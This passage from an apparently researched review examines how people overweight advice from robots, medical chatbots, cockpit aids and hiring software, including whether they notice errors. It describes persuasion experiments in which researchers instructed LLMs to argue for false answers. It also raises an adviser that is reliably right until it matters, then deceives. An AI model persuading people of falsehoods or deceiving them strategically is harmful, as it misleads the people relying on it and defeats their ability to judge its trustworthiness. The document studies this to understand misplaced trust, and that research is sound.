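The fire, drone and balloon experiments had no human adviser, so even the drone results show only that people overweighted the advice relative to its accuracy, not relative to the same advice from a person. Schneier asked whether people would have trusted the evacuation robot more or less than a man in a hazmat suit or an obviously panicky student. Human instructions can be just as dangerous. Wagner notes that announcements during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center told people to return to their desks.

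The virtual evacuation came closest to testing a robot against a human guide. When a crowd ran the other way, the share of participants who followed a robot that had made no earlier mistakes fell from 75% to 45%. This suggests that robots lose influence when people disagree with them, but a crowd's movement is also evidence of where the danger is, and a single human guide might have had less influence than the crowd.

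Experiments that compare a machine with one person have mostly used embarrassing or dull requests. In *Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019), either a woman or an animated female character asked 60 women over a video call to do things like imitate a monkey or throw a coffee cup on the floor. The woman and the character had similar authority. The paper also cites an experiment by Menne in which 77% of people carried out every odd request when a human asked and 76% did when a robot asked.

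People were again more willing to continue dull work for a human than for a robot. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a coach urged participants to continue practising a difficult visual search task after they had asked to stop. In the first of the paper's two studies, participants continued for about 22 minutes with a human coach and about 10 with either of two robots.

*Robots in the moral loop* is the closest match to the drone task. In this field study, participants received advice on ethical military decisions from a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none described following it blindly, even when they agreed with its advice. These comments describe trust and don't show how often participants changed their decisions. The robot also gave moral advice, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' robot only claimed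 to have seen a symbol on a photograph, which people may find much easier to believe from a machine.

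## Wrong medical advice

Most of the robot experiments had no human adviser for comparison, but medical studies usually compare the machine with a doctor or nurse, whose training gives people a good reason to prefer their advice. Two sets of experiments on written answers had results that seem to conflict about whether people discount a machine's medical advice. In one, participants were less willing to follow advice when they believed that an AI had helped to write it. In the other, participants who did not know the source were about as willing to follow an AI's inaccurate answers as doctors' answers.

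### Accurate answers under an AI label

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,050 people four short exchanges from a supposed health platform. In each, a patient asked about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux, and received one answer. A third of participants read that a doctor had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had worked together. Everyone read the same accurate answers, which ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted and a doctor had edited and checked.

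Participants rated the answers 0.28 standard deviations less reliable with the AI label than with the doctor label (95% interval 0.13 to 0.43). The joint label lowered the rating by almost the same amount, 0.29, so saying a doctor was involved did not remove the penalty. The AI labels also made the answers seem less empathetic, but no harder to understand.

In a second experiment, 1,230 people representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity also rated how willing they were to follow the advice. Willingness was at least 0.31 standard deviations lower when the label mentioned AI than when it named only a doctor. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.31 means that someone who saw the doctor label would be more willing than someone who saw an AI label about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The label therefore had a modest but clear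 effect, unlike in the policy message result described earlier.

At the end, participants could save a link to the fictitious service that had supposedly produced the answers. The link was saved by 19.3% of participants with the doctor label, 18.5% with the AI label and 22.9% with the joint label. These figures imply a 95% interval for the difference between the AI and doctor labels from about 6 percentage points lower with the AI label to about 5 higher. Participants were therefore about as interested in trying the service with the AI label as with the doctor label, even though they said they were less willing to follow an AI's advice. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that saving a link is not the same as following advice, but it was the only choice in the study that went beyond giving an opinion.

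The advice was sound, so discounting it would have made people worse off. Discounting could protect people from wrong advice, but this experiment included none, so it did not test whether they discount wrong advice too.

### Inaccurate answers from a hidden source

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) did include poor answers. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients, and also used the language model GPT-3 to answer them. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help, but that "this is not guaranteed".

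Four doctors judged whether each of GPT-3's answers was accurate, with a choice of "yes", "maybe" and "no". By their combined verdicts, 56% of the answers were of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy. The researchers then picked 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 by HealthTap's doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people without information about the source each read ten of these at random and imagined being the patient. Their average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

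| Rating | Doctor | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Advice is trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Advice is complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would seek medical attention afterwards | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People's willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer. Their average willingness was 0.17 points higher for low-accuracy AI answers than for doctors' answers, but with roughly 320 ratings of each kind, the margin of error for that gap is at least 0.18 points. People may therefore have been as willing to follow the AI as the doctors, or somewhat more willing, but they are unlikely to have been much less willing.

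In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right between 50% and 53% of the time, which is close to chance, yet their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

An answer counted as "low accuracy" if most of the four doctors chose "maybe" or worse, even if none chose "no", so the label is milder than "wrong" or "dangerous". The doctors also seem to have known that they were grading an AI. In a further test, doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers as less accurate than those from HealthTap, while six other doctors who did not know the source found no significant difference. Some of the low grades may therefore reflect the doctors' distrust of AI.

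The HealthTap doctors' answers were also easy to improve on. They were brief forum posts, and some that Shekar and colleagues quote contain typing errors and disjointed sentences. Participants rated their understanding of the doctors' answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.48 for the low-accuracy AI answers. Length does not explain the difference, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, and their scores on a standard readability measure did not differ significantly either. A low-accuracy AI answer might do less well against a carefully written letter from a doctor.

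### What happens when the label and the text combine

Reis and colleagues measured the label effect, and Shekar and colleagues' main experiment measured the content effect. The two results are compatible because these effects work in opposite directions, as they did for relationship advice.

In Shekar and colleagues' data, people were more willing to follow GPT-3's advice than the doctors', by about 0.29 standard deviations when GPT-3's advice was accurate and 0.15 when it was not. The AI label in the other study lowered willingness by about 0.31. If these effects simply add up, a rough estimate is that people who know the source would be about as willing to follow an AI's accurate answer as a forum doctor's, and 0.16 standard deviations less willing to follow its inaccurate answer than the doctor's.

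This calculation mixes different answers and different groups of people, so its exact figures mean little. In it, the label reduces people's willingness to follow good and bad answers by the same amount, so they would be no better at telling one from the other.

In a third experiment, Shekar and colleagues told 100 people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, whatever the true source. The labels made little difference to most ratings. Participants trusted GPT-3's accurate answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not significantly raise their trust in its inaccurate answers.

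Taken at face value, this means people discount a machine's good medical advice but not its bad advice, the reverse of what would protect them. But only about 33 people saw each label. Groups of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 standard deviations or more in average ratings, and that is more than twice the effects that Reis and colleagues found. The study could easily have missed people discounting the inaccurate answers.

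### Whether readers notice the error

A label matters less if people can tell that the advice is wrong. Shekar and colleagues' participants rated the inaccurate answers slightly below the accurate ones, so they may have noticed a difference. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found a much bigger gap. They asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, heartburn, headaches with disturbed vision, and fever in a child. Averaged over the answers, 75% of participants agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate.

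Some errors were easier to spot than others. Only 11% accepted the wrong advice about heartburn, but 36% accepted the wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision. For chest pain, 27% accepted the wrong advice and another 31% were undecided.

Participants probably had an easier task than patients do. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write deliberately inaccurate answers, which may be more obviously wrong than the mistakes a chatbot makes by accident. Asking people whether advice is accurate also invites them to look for faults. The researchers decided which answers were accurate without having a clinician review them. Still, their results suggest that lay readers can catch some errors. Training would help them catch more, although faulty decision aids mislead clinicians too. Since every answer came from a chatbot, the study cannot show whether people would notice the same errors more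 or less often if they came from a doctor.

### Advice that sounds right

People who cannot check medical advice may judge it by whether it sounds right. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, compared the influence of that impression with that of the source. They told 1,502 American adults that advice to a fictional patient came from a human nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. The advice was always accurate, but it was either intuitive or counterintuitive. For example, a patient with chest discomfort was told either to seek emergency care or, because other details made a heart attack unlikely, to treat it as acid reflux.

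Participants rated from 1 ("definitely no") to 4 ("definitely yes") whether the patient should take the advice. The human nurse's advice averaged 3.36, the AI nurse's 3.20 and ChatGPT's 3.22. The machines' advice was rated roughly a quarter of a standard deviation lower, close to the discount that Reis and colleagues found with a doctor. All three averages were well above the midpoint of 2.5, so most people who discounted the machine's advice probably still thought the patient should take it.

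Intuitive advice averaged 3.40 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, a larger gap than between the human and the machines. The gap was 0.16 points for a question about diet and 0.41 for the chest discomfort. People discounted machine advice by about the same amount whether it was intuitive or counterintuitive. If the two effects are additive, intuitive advice from the AI nurse would score about 3.34 and counterintuitive advice from the human nurse about 3.22.

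This suggests how people could trust a machine's wrong advice more than a person's correct advice. If an error fits common sense and the truth does not, the label may not lower trust enough to offset this. But the experiment included no errors. Landrum told Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that it measured people's opinions of the advice, not their ability to spot mistakes in it.

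Trust in the machine also varied with people's attitudes to medicine. Landrum and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". Those who agreed more strongly tended to see the AI nurse as more competent (a correlation of 0.18), but not ChatGPT. These may be the people least likely to check a machine's advice with a doctor. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and Landrum cautions that it needs to be replicated.

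### What people do with a chatbot's suggestions

*CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how 1,298 people in the UK decided what to do about medical symptoms. Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios, which described the symptoms as if they were the participant's own. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Some had to consult one of three LLMs: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control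 group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

The models were good at identifying conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but the participants often left those conditions out of their answers.

| Stage | Answers or conversations with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 91% to 99% |
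| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition (1.76 times the odds), but the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action. Overall, about 43% of choices were correct, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

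Some participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person added details later in only seven of these. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people used very similar words to describe symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

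The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% would have been relevant, so they were barely able to separate good suggestions from bad ones. Simple trust or distrust of the machine cannot explain why they ignored many correct suggestions and accepted many wrong ones.

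Some participants steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one withheld information to test its suggestions. But another justified a decision by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The trial compared chatbots with people's usual sources but had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have handled a nurse's suggestions better. Bean and colleagues point out that participants did not feel the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Fear could make people more careful or more eager to accept reassurance.

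### Newer models

All of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. Shekar and colleagues used GPT-3, Reis and colleagues used text drafted by ChatGPT 3.5, and Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the results of tests for this depend heavily on the format of the question.

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the researchers gave the chatbot 60 written cases in 16 versions each. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases.

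In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) note that the figure for emergencies rests on only four cases, each in 16 versions. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With the original instructions, which told the models to answer with one letter and ask no questions, 82% of all answers were acceptable and 17% of answers to the four emergencies were not urgent enough.

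When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the share of answers to emergency cases that were not urgent enough rose to 50%. But all of those answers told the patient to see someone the same day, which the scoring scale rates as less urgent than emergency care. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. A real patient could reply with that information, but a test with a single message cannot score the rest of the conversation.

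Current chatbots may express high confidence even when they are wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had chatbots assess 112 psychiatric cases and rate their own confidence. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of an emergency 23 times, always with high confidence. Because 96% of all their confidence ratings were high, the ratings were almost useless for spotting errors. Someone who followed advice because the AI seemed confident, as one of Bean and colleagues' participants did, would have followed all 23 mistakes.

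None of these tests of newer models included people who had to decide whether to follow the advice. Better models should cause less harm overall because they give less wrong advice. But people may not get better at rejecting the errors that remain, and could even become less watchful as errors become rarer.

### A case of bromide poisoning

At least one person has come to serious harm after consulting a chatbot about his health. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors detained him for psychiatric care. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the normal upper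 limit. He recovered during a three-week stay.

Once he had improved, the man explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride. He could find advice only on eating less sodium, so he decided to try eliminating chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The clinicians could confirm the poisoning, but they had only the patient's account of the chatbot's part in it. They had no access to the conversation and inferred from its timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man could have received such an answer, but this test does not show that he did.

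It is therefore uncertain whether the advice was wrong. Eichenberger and colleagues think the statement about swapping chloride for bromide probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. If so, the answer may have been correct for those uses and become dangerous only when the man applied it to food. If he had said he wanted to eat the substitute, the same answer would have been a serious error. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

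Like the case of the attorney who submitted false information, this one includes no comparison with human advice, so it cannot show that the man overweighted what the chatbot told him. He had studied nutrition at college and had already decided to experiment on himself, so he might have acted on the same suggestion from a friend or an online forum. The clinicians criticize the content of the advice, and consider it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute. If they are right, the chatbot could have caused this injury even if the man trusted it no more than he would have trusted a doctor.

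## Advisers that are repeatedly wrong

A person who follows one piece of wrong medical advice may have had no way of knowing it was wrong, but an adviser that is repeatedly wrong gives people more chances to notice. Experiments with cockpit aids, hiring software and chatbots suggest that people learn to distrust such a machine when something reveals its errors, and learn very little otherwise.

### False prompts and missing prompts

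Early research on this question came from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker. Half had a computer aid that told them when to respond. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

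The aid worked correctly for 88 of 100 events. It gave no prompt for six events that needed a response and gave false prompts for six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts (65%), although the instruments contradicted every one. They did so despite underestimating the aid's reliability.

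Both kinds of mistake are forms of automation bias. Acting on a false prompt is an *error of commission*, and missing something that the aid failed to flag is an *error of omission*. A chatbot user may likewise take a wrong dose that the chatbot recommended, or overlook a drug interaction that it didn't mention. Errors of omission are harder to catch because there is no statement to check.

Professional pilots make these mistakes too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They had been reminded beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, and they said afterwards that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots who felt accountable for their performance checked the automation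 more and made fewer errors, but that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots also tended to "remember" signs of a fault that had not been there, so their accounts of why they trusted a machine may be unreliable.

In another of Skitka's experiments, students obeyed about as many false prompts in pairs as alone, and adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no significant difference. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of false prompts they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of events they missed.

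Radiologists have shown the same bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave radiologists AI suggestions for classifying breast scans. Wrong suggestions affected radiologists at every level of experience, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. But nobody in the study read scans without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so it doesn't measure how much worse they did than they would have alone.

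AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a different experiment, on errors of omission. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye measurements showed that readers also looked less at these cases.

Like the drone experiment, these studies had no human adviser, so they show overweighting only by the standard of accuracy.

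### Chatbots with good and bad records

The fullest evidence on conversational advisers comes from four experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer and then discussed five of the questions by text message with an adviser, usually an LLM. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. They told participants that the adviser might not always be correct.

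The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows the share of participants who then switched to the adviser's answer.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
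|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, LLM | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second, LLM | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third, LLM | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third, LLM | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth, LLM | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| Fourth, another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The figures differ so much between experiments partly because the last question differed. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to it, averaging just over 20%. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, averaging 95%, so the adviser was always wrong.

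The 67% in the third experiment is therefore the share of people who gave up a correct answer, of which they had been almost certain, when an adviser that had been right four times gave a wrong one. Feedback cut the influence of an adviser with a bad record from 48% to 21%, but raised the influence of one with a good record from 38% to 67%. It protects people from an adviser that is always wrong, but makes them more likely to follow a mistake by one that is usually right.

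Without feedback, the adviser with the bad record persuaded slightly more people than the one with the good record. This difference could easily be chance, because the two groups had only 97 people in total and the margin of error was about 20 percentage points. The second experiment also found no sign that people distinguished between the two advisers.

Some people would have switched without being persuaded, because they were unsure. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as

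(1 − c) / 2

where *c* is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence at all would switch half the time, and someone who was certain would never switch. On this basis, about 40% of people in the first experiment would have switched anyway, so the 61% who followed an adviser with four errors behind it is less extreme than it looks. In the third experiment, the expected share was only about 3%. The 48% who followed the wrong adviser without feedback had nearly all changed their minds because of what it wrote.

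Jones and colleagues found that trust was high from the start and fell when people saw errors, although they had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust as the adviser proved itself. In the first experiment, people sided with the always-wrong adviser in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. There was no such decline without feedback.

People's opinions of the adviser changed more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, people who had seen the adviser make four errors rated their willingness to rely on it in real life at 2.5 out of 7, yet most had just followed its advice. Asking users whether they trust a chatbot could therefore overstate how well protected they are from bad advice.

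### When people resisted

True claims had only a weak advantage over false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. LLMs persuaded people 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71% when they argued for the wrong one. The estimated gap was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

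Confidence is a poor safeguard, however, because people were often confident in wrong answers. They were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

The advantage for true claims also depended on conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. Among those without feedback, early hints were no more persuasive when they were true (25%) than when they were false (32%). In conversation, the figures were 81% for true claims and 48% for false ones, probably because having to defend a false claim exposed its weaknesses. When the LLMs argued for a false answer against someone who disagreed, they abandoned their position in 11% of conversations across the four experiments. All of these cases involved GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments. GPT-5 never gave way in 702 conversations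 in the fourth, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 did so most often.

Even people who rejected false claims did not become more sceptical of the adviser. In the third experiment, participants without feedback resisted the always-wrong adviser more often in the early conversations, but were no less likely to follow it in the last one. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

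People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about this was associated with 3.9 percentage points less persuasion. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no more resistant. The adviser was more persuasive when it began by flattering the participant, but flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

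### Wrong answers from chatbots and from people

The overall rates at which participants followed LLM and human advisers (83% and 65%) come from the fourth experiment. They include all five conversations, and in many of them the adviser had supported the participant's own answer. The last conversation is a better test of harmful advice, because the adviser always disagreed and was wrong about half the time:

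| Adviser | Persuaded people when right | Persuaded people when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 78% | 63% |
| Another participant | 65% | 33% |

People accepted factually wrong advice almost twice as often from the LLM. Each figure in the last column is based on roughly 60 or 70 people, so the gap has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points and is very likely real. The gap was larger for wrong advice than for right advice, but not by a statistically significant amount.

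Most of this effect seems to come from the content of the messages. The researchers called both the LLM and the human "an advisor", and the LLM's messages were about four times as long. Believing that the adviser was an AI may also have played some part, since 94% of those who talked to the LLM recognised it as one. But about half of those who talked to a person also thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief changed how often they were persuaded by only four points.

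The human advisers were also at a disadvantage. They were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer, and about half the time they had chosen a different one themselves. They persuaded 26% of people when they argued for a wrong answer they had rejected, and 43% when they argued for a wrong answer they had given themselves. The second case is closer to ordinary bad advice, which people usually give sincerely. Its 43% is still lower than the LLM's 63%, though a human adviser who knew the subject, such as a physics teacher, might well have matched the LLM.

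Errors reduced the LLM's influence more than they reduced a person's. An LLM that had been right half the time persuaded 35 percentage points fewer people than one that had always been right. For human advisers, the difference was 6 points. This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in people. But the LLM still persuaded at least as many people as the human when both had been right half the time (55% against 45%), because it was much more persuasive than the human when both had always been right.

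The experiment had no adviser that was always wrong and no group without feedback, so it cannot show whether people would keep believing a consistently wrong person for as long as they believed a consistently wrong chatbot.

### Wrong hiring advice under two labels

In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of labelling advice as human or AI. Participants played recruiters who judged 16 résumés against a list of criteria that half of the applicants met. Some participants also saw a verdict on each applicant from an earlier screening, which was wrong for a quarter of the résumés. The researchers attributed the verdicts either to a newly hired colleague or to newly installed AI software. The wrong verdicts were factual errors that could also lose an applicant a job.

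| Share of correct decisions | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 242 human resources employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

There were only two possible decisions, so anyone who decided incorrectly after wrong advice had followed it. The regression results imply that students followed wrong advice about 45% of the time when it was labeled as coming from the AI and 38% when it was labeled as coming from the colleague. For the human resources employees, the figures were about 45% and 42%.

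Students made better decisions overall with the colleague's advice than with the AI's, apparently mostly because they rejected more of the colleague's errors. Cecil et al. interpret this as a slight aversion to AI, but it would mean that students overweighted the AI's wrong advice. The evidence is weak, because the students' difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as attitudes to AI, and the employees' difference was not significant. Still, neither group showed any sign of discounting the AI's wrong advice.

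Three further experiments with 791 students tested whether explanations would help people spot the AI's errors. In two, the software highlighted the words that had supposedly influenced its verdict, once with a time limit and once without. In the third, red and green bars showed how far the applicant met each criterion, so a wrong verdict could visibly contradict the bars. None of the explanations significantly improved decisions after wrong advice, and the bars made people more confident in those decisions.

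### Copying ChatGPT's answers

People in these experiments received advice whether they wanted it or not, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants choose whether to ask for it. Their three experiments used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

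Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

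Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. If the chatbot's wrong answers affected only the people who opened the chat, they lowered that group's accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

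Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone accepted it without scrutiny, because they could have thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing. People's confidence is more telling. Those with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers overall (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

A 30-second time limit made people less accurate but did not make them follow the chatbot's wrong answers more often. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

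Shaw and Nave tested the payments and the feedback only together, so either could have caused the improvement. The combination also did not reduce how much the chatbot's errors lowered participants' accuracy. The table compares accuracy when the chatbot was wrong with accuracy on the one puzzle each participant solved without it.

| | Without the chatbot | When the chatbot was wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
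| Ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles overall, but wrong advice still cancelled much of that gain. There is no sign that the loss from wrong advice was smaller with payment and feedback than without them, though the difference between the two losses may be due to chance.

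Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers. Across the three experiments, those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to follow them, which matches the pattern Jones and colleagues found.

### Why people seldom find out

Participants in these experiments got immediate, unambiguous feedback from a source they had no reason to doubt. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is rare in real life. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so errors are hard for them to notice. The results of financial, dietary or career advice may take years to appear, and by then they are hard to separate from the effects of other causes. Someone who fails to get a job after using a chatbot's cover letter cannot tell whether the letter was to blame. Some questions, such as why a friend stopped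 calling, may never have a confirmed answer.

Feedback can also be one-sided. A recruiter who follows bad advice from software to hire someone will probably discover the mistake, but one who follows bad advice to reject someone will not see how that person would have done. The software could therefore seem better to the recruiter than it is.

People cannot learn when to overrule an adviser if they never see how its predictions turn out. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The tool does not show officials how its past predictions turned out. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove that officials trust the tool too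 much, because the first covers all its assessments and the second covers only the high-risk ones.

The timing of the advice may make this worse. In experiments by Agudo and colleagues, people judged whether defendants were guilty, using witness statements and assessments from a supposed AI. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before making their own judgement, which is the usual order in public administration.

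### Is it reasonable to follow a usually accurate adviser?

Following a machine that is sometimes wrong may still be a good policy if it is usually right. Shaw and Nave accept this, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", and several of the results support them. In Skitka's experiment, students with the faulty aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid led to about 11 more correct responses when it worked and about 6 fewer when it failed. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful only when it failed in about 20% of events.

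The hiring experiments support the defence even more clearly. The advice was right 75% of the time, but participants who received it in the first two experiments made the correct decision only 67% to 70% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. Cecil and colleagues describe them as over-relying on wrong advice, which is true of the individual cases where the advice was wrong. But they probably relied on the advice too little by the standard of Guo and colleagues, who judge a policy over all disagreements. Someone who always copied Shaw and Nave's chatbot, which was wrong half the time, would still have scored 50%, slightly better than the 46% that people scored alone.

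Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had another reason to trust bad advice. LLMs can normally answer such questions correctly, and these gave wrong answers only because the researchers had told them to. Without feedback, participants could recognize an adviser that was always wrong only by the quality of its arguments. How often it agreed with them didn't help, because the researchers chose questions that participants got right about half the time, and every adviser, including those that were always right, agreed with them half the time.

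Even after feedback, following the adviser could sometimes make sense. Suppose someone's past experience of chatbots is worth ten earlier answers, nine of them right. After four errors in a row, they would estimate its accuracy as

9 / (10 + 4) ≈ 64%

In the first experiment, participants' low confidence in their last answer implies that they gave it about a 60% chance of being right. By their own estimate, they would do slightly better to follow the adviser. If they were 95% sure of an answer, they clearly should not follow the adviser, and most people in the third experiment didn't.

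This defence of relying on advice is weaker when the advice is easy to check. Skitka's students had gauges that they knew were always right, so they could have kept most of the aid's benefit by treating it as a reminder to look and ignoring any prompt that the gauges contradicted. Shaw and Nave's participants did better with payment and feedback, which shows that they could often have solved the puzzles themselves. When people cannot check the advice, relying on it is easier to justify, but a bad adviser can also mislead them for longer.

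It also assumes that an adviser's past accuracy predicts whether its next answer will be right. That is plausible if its errors are accidents, but not if someone has instructed it to be right most of the time and wrong when it matters. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study could not tell these cases apart. After four wrong answers in the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7), although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them.

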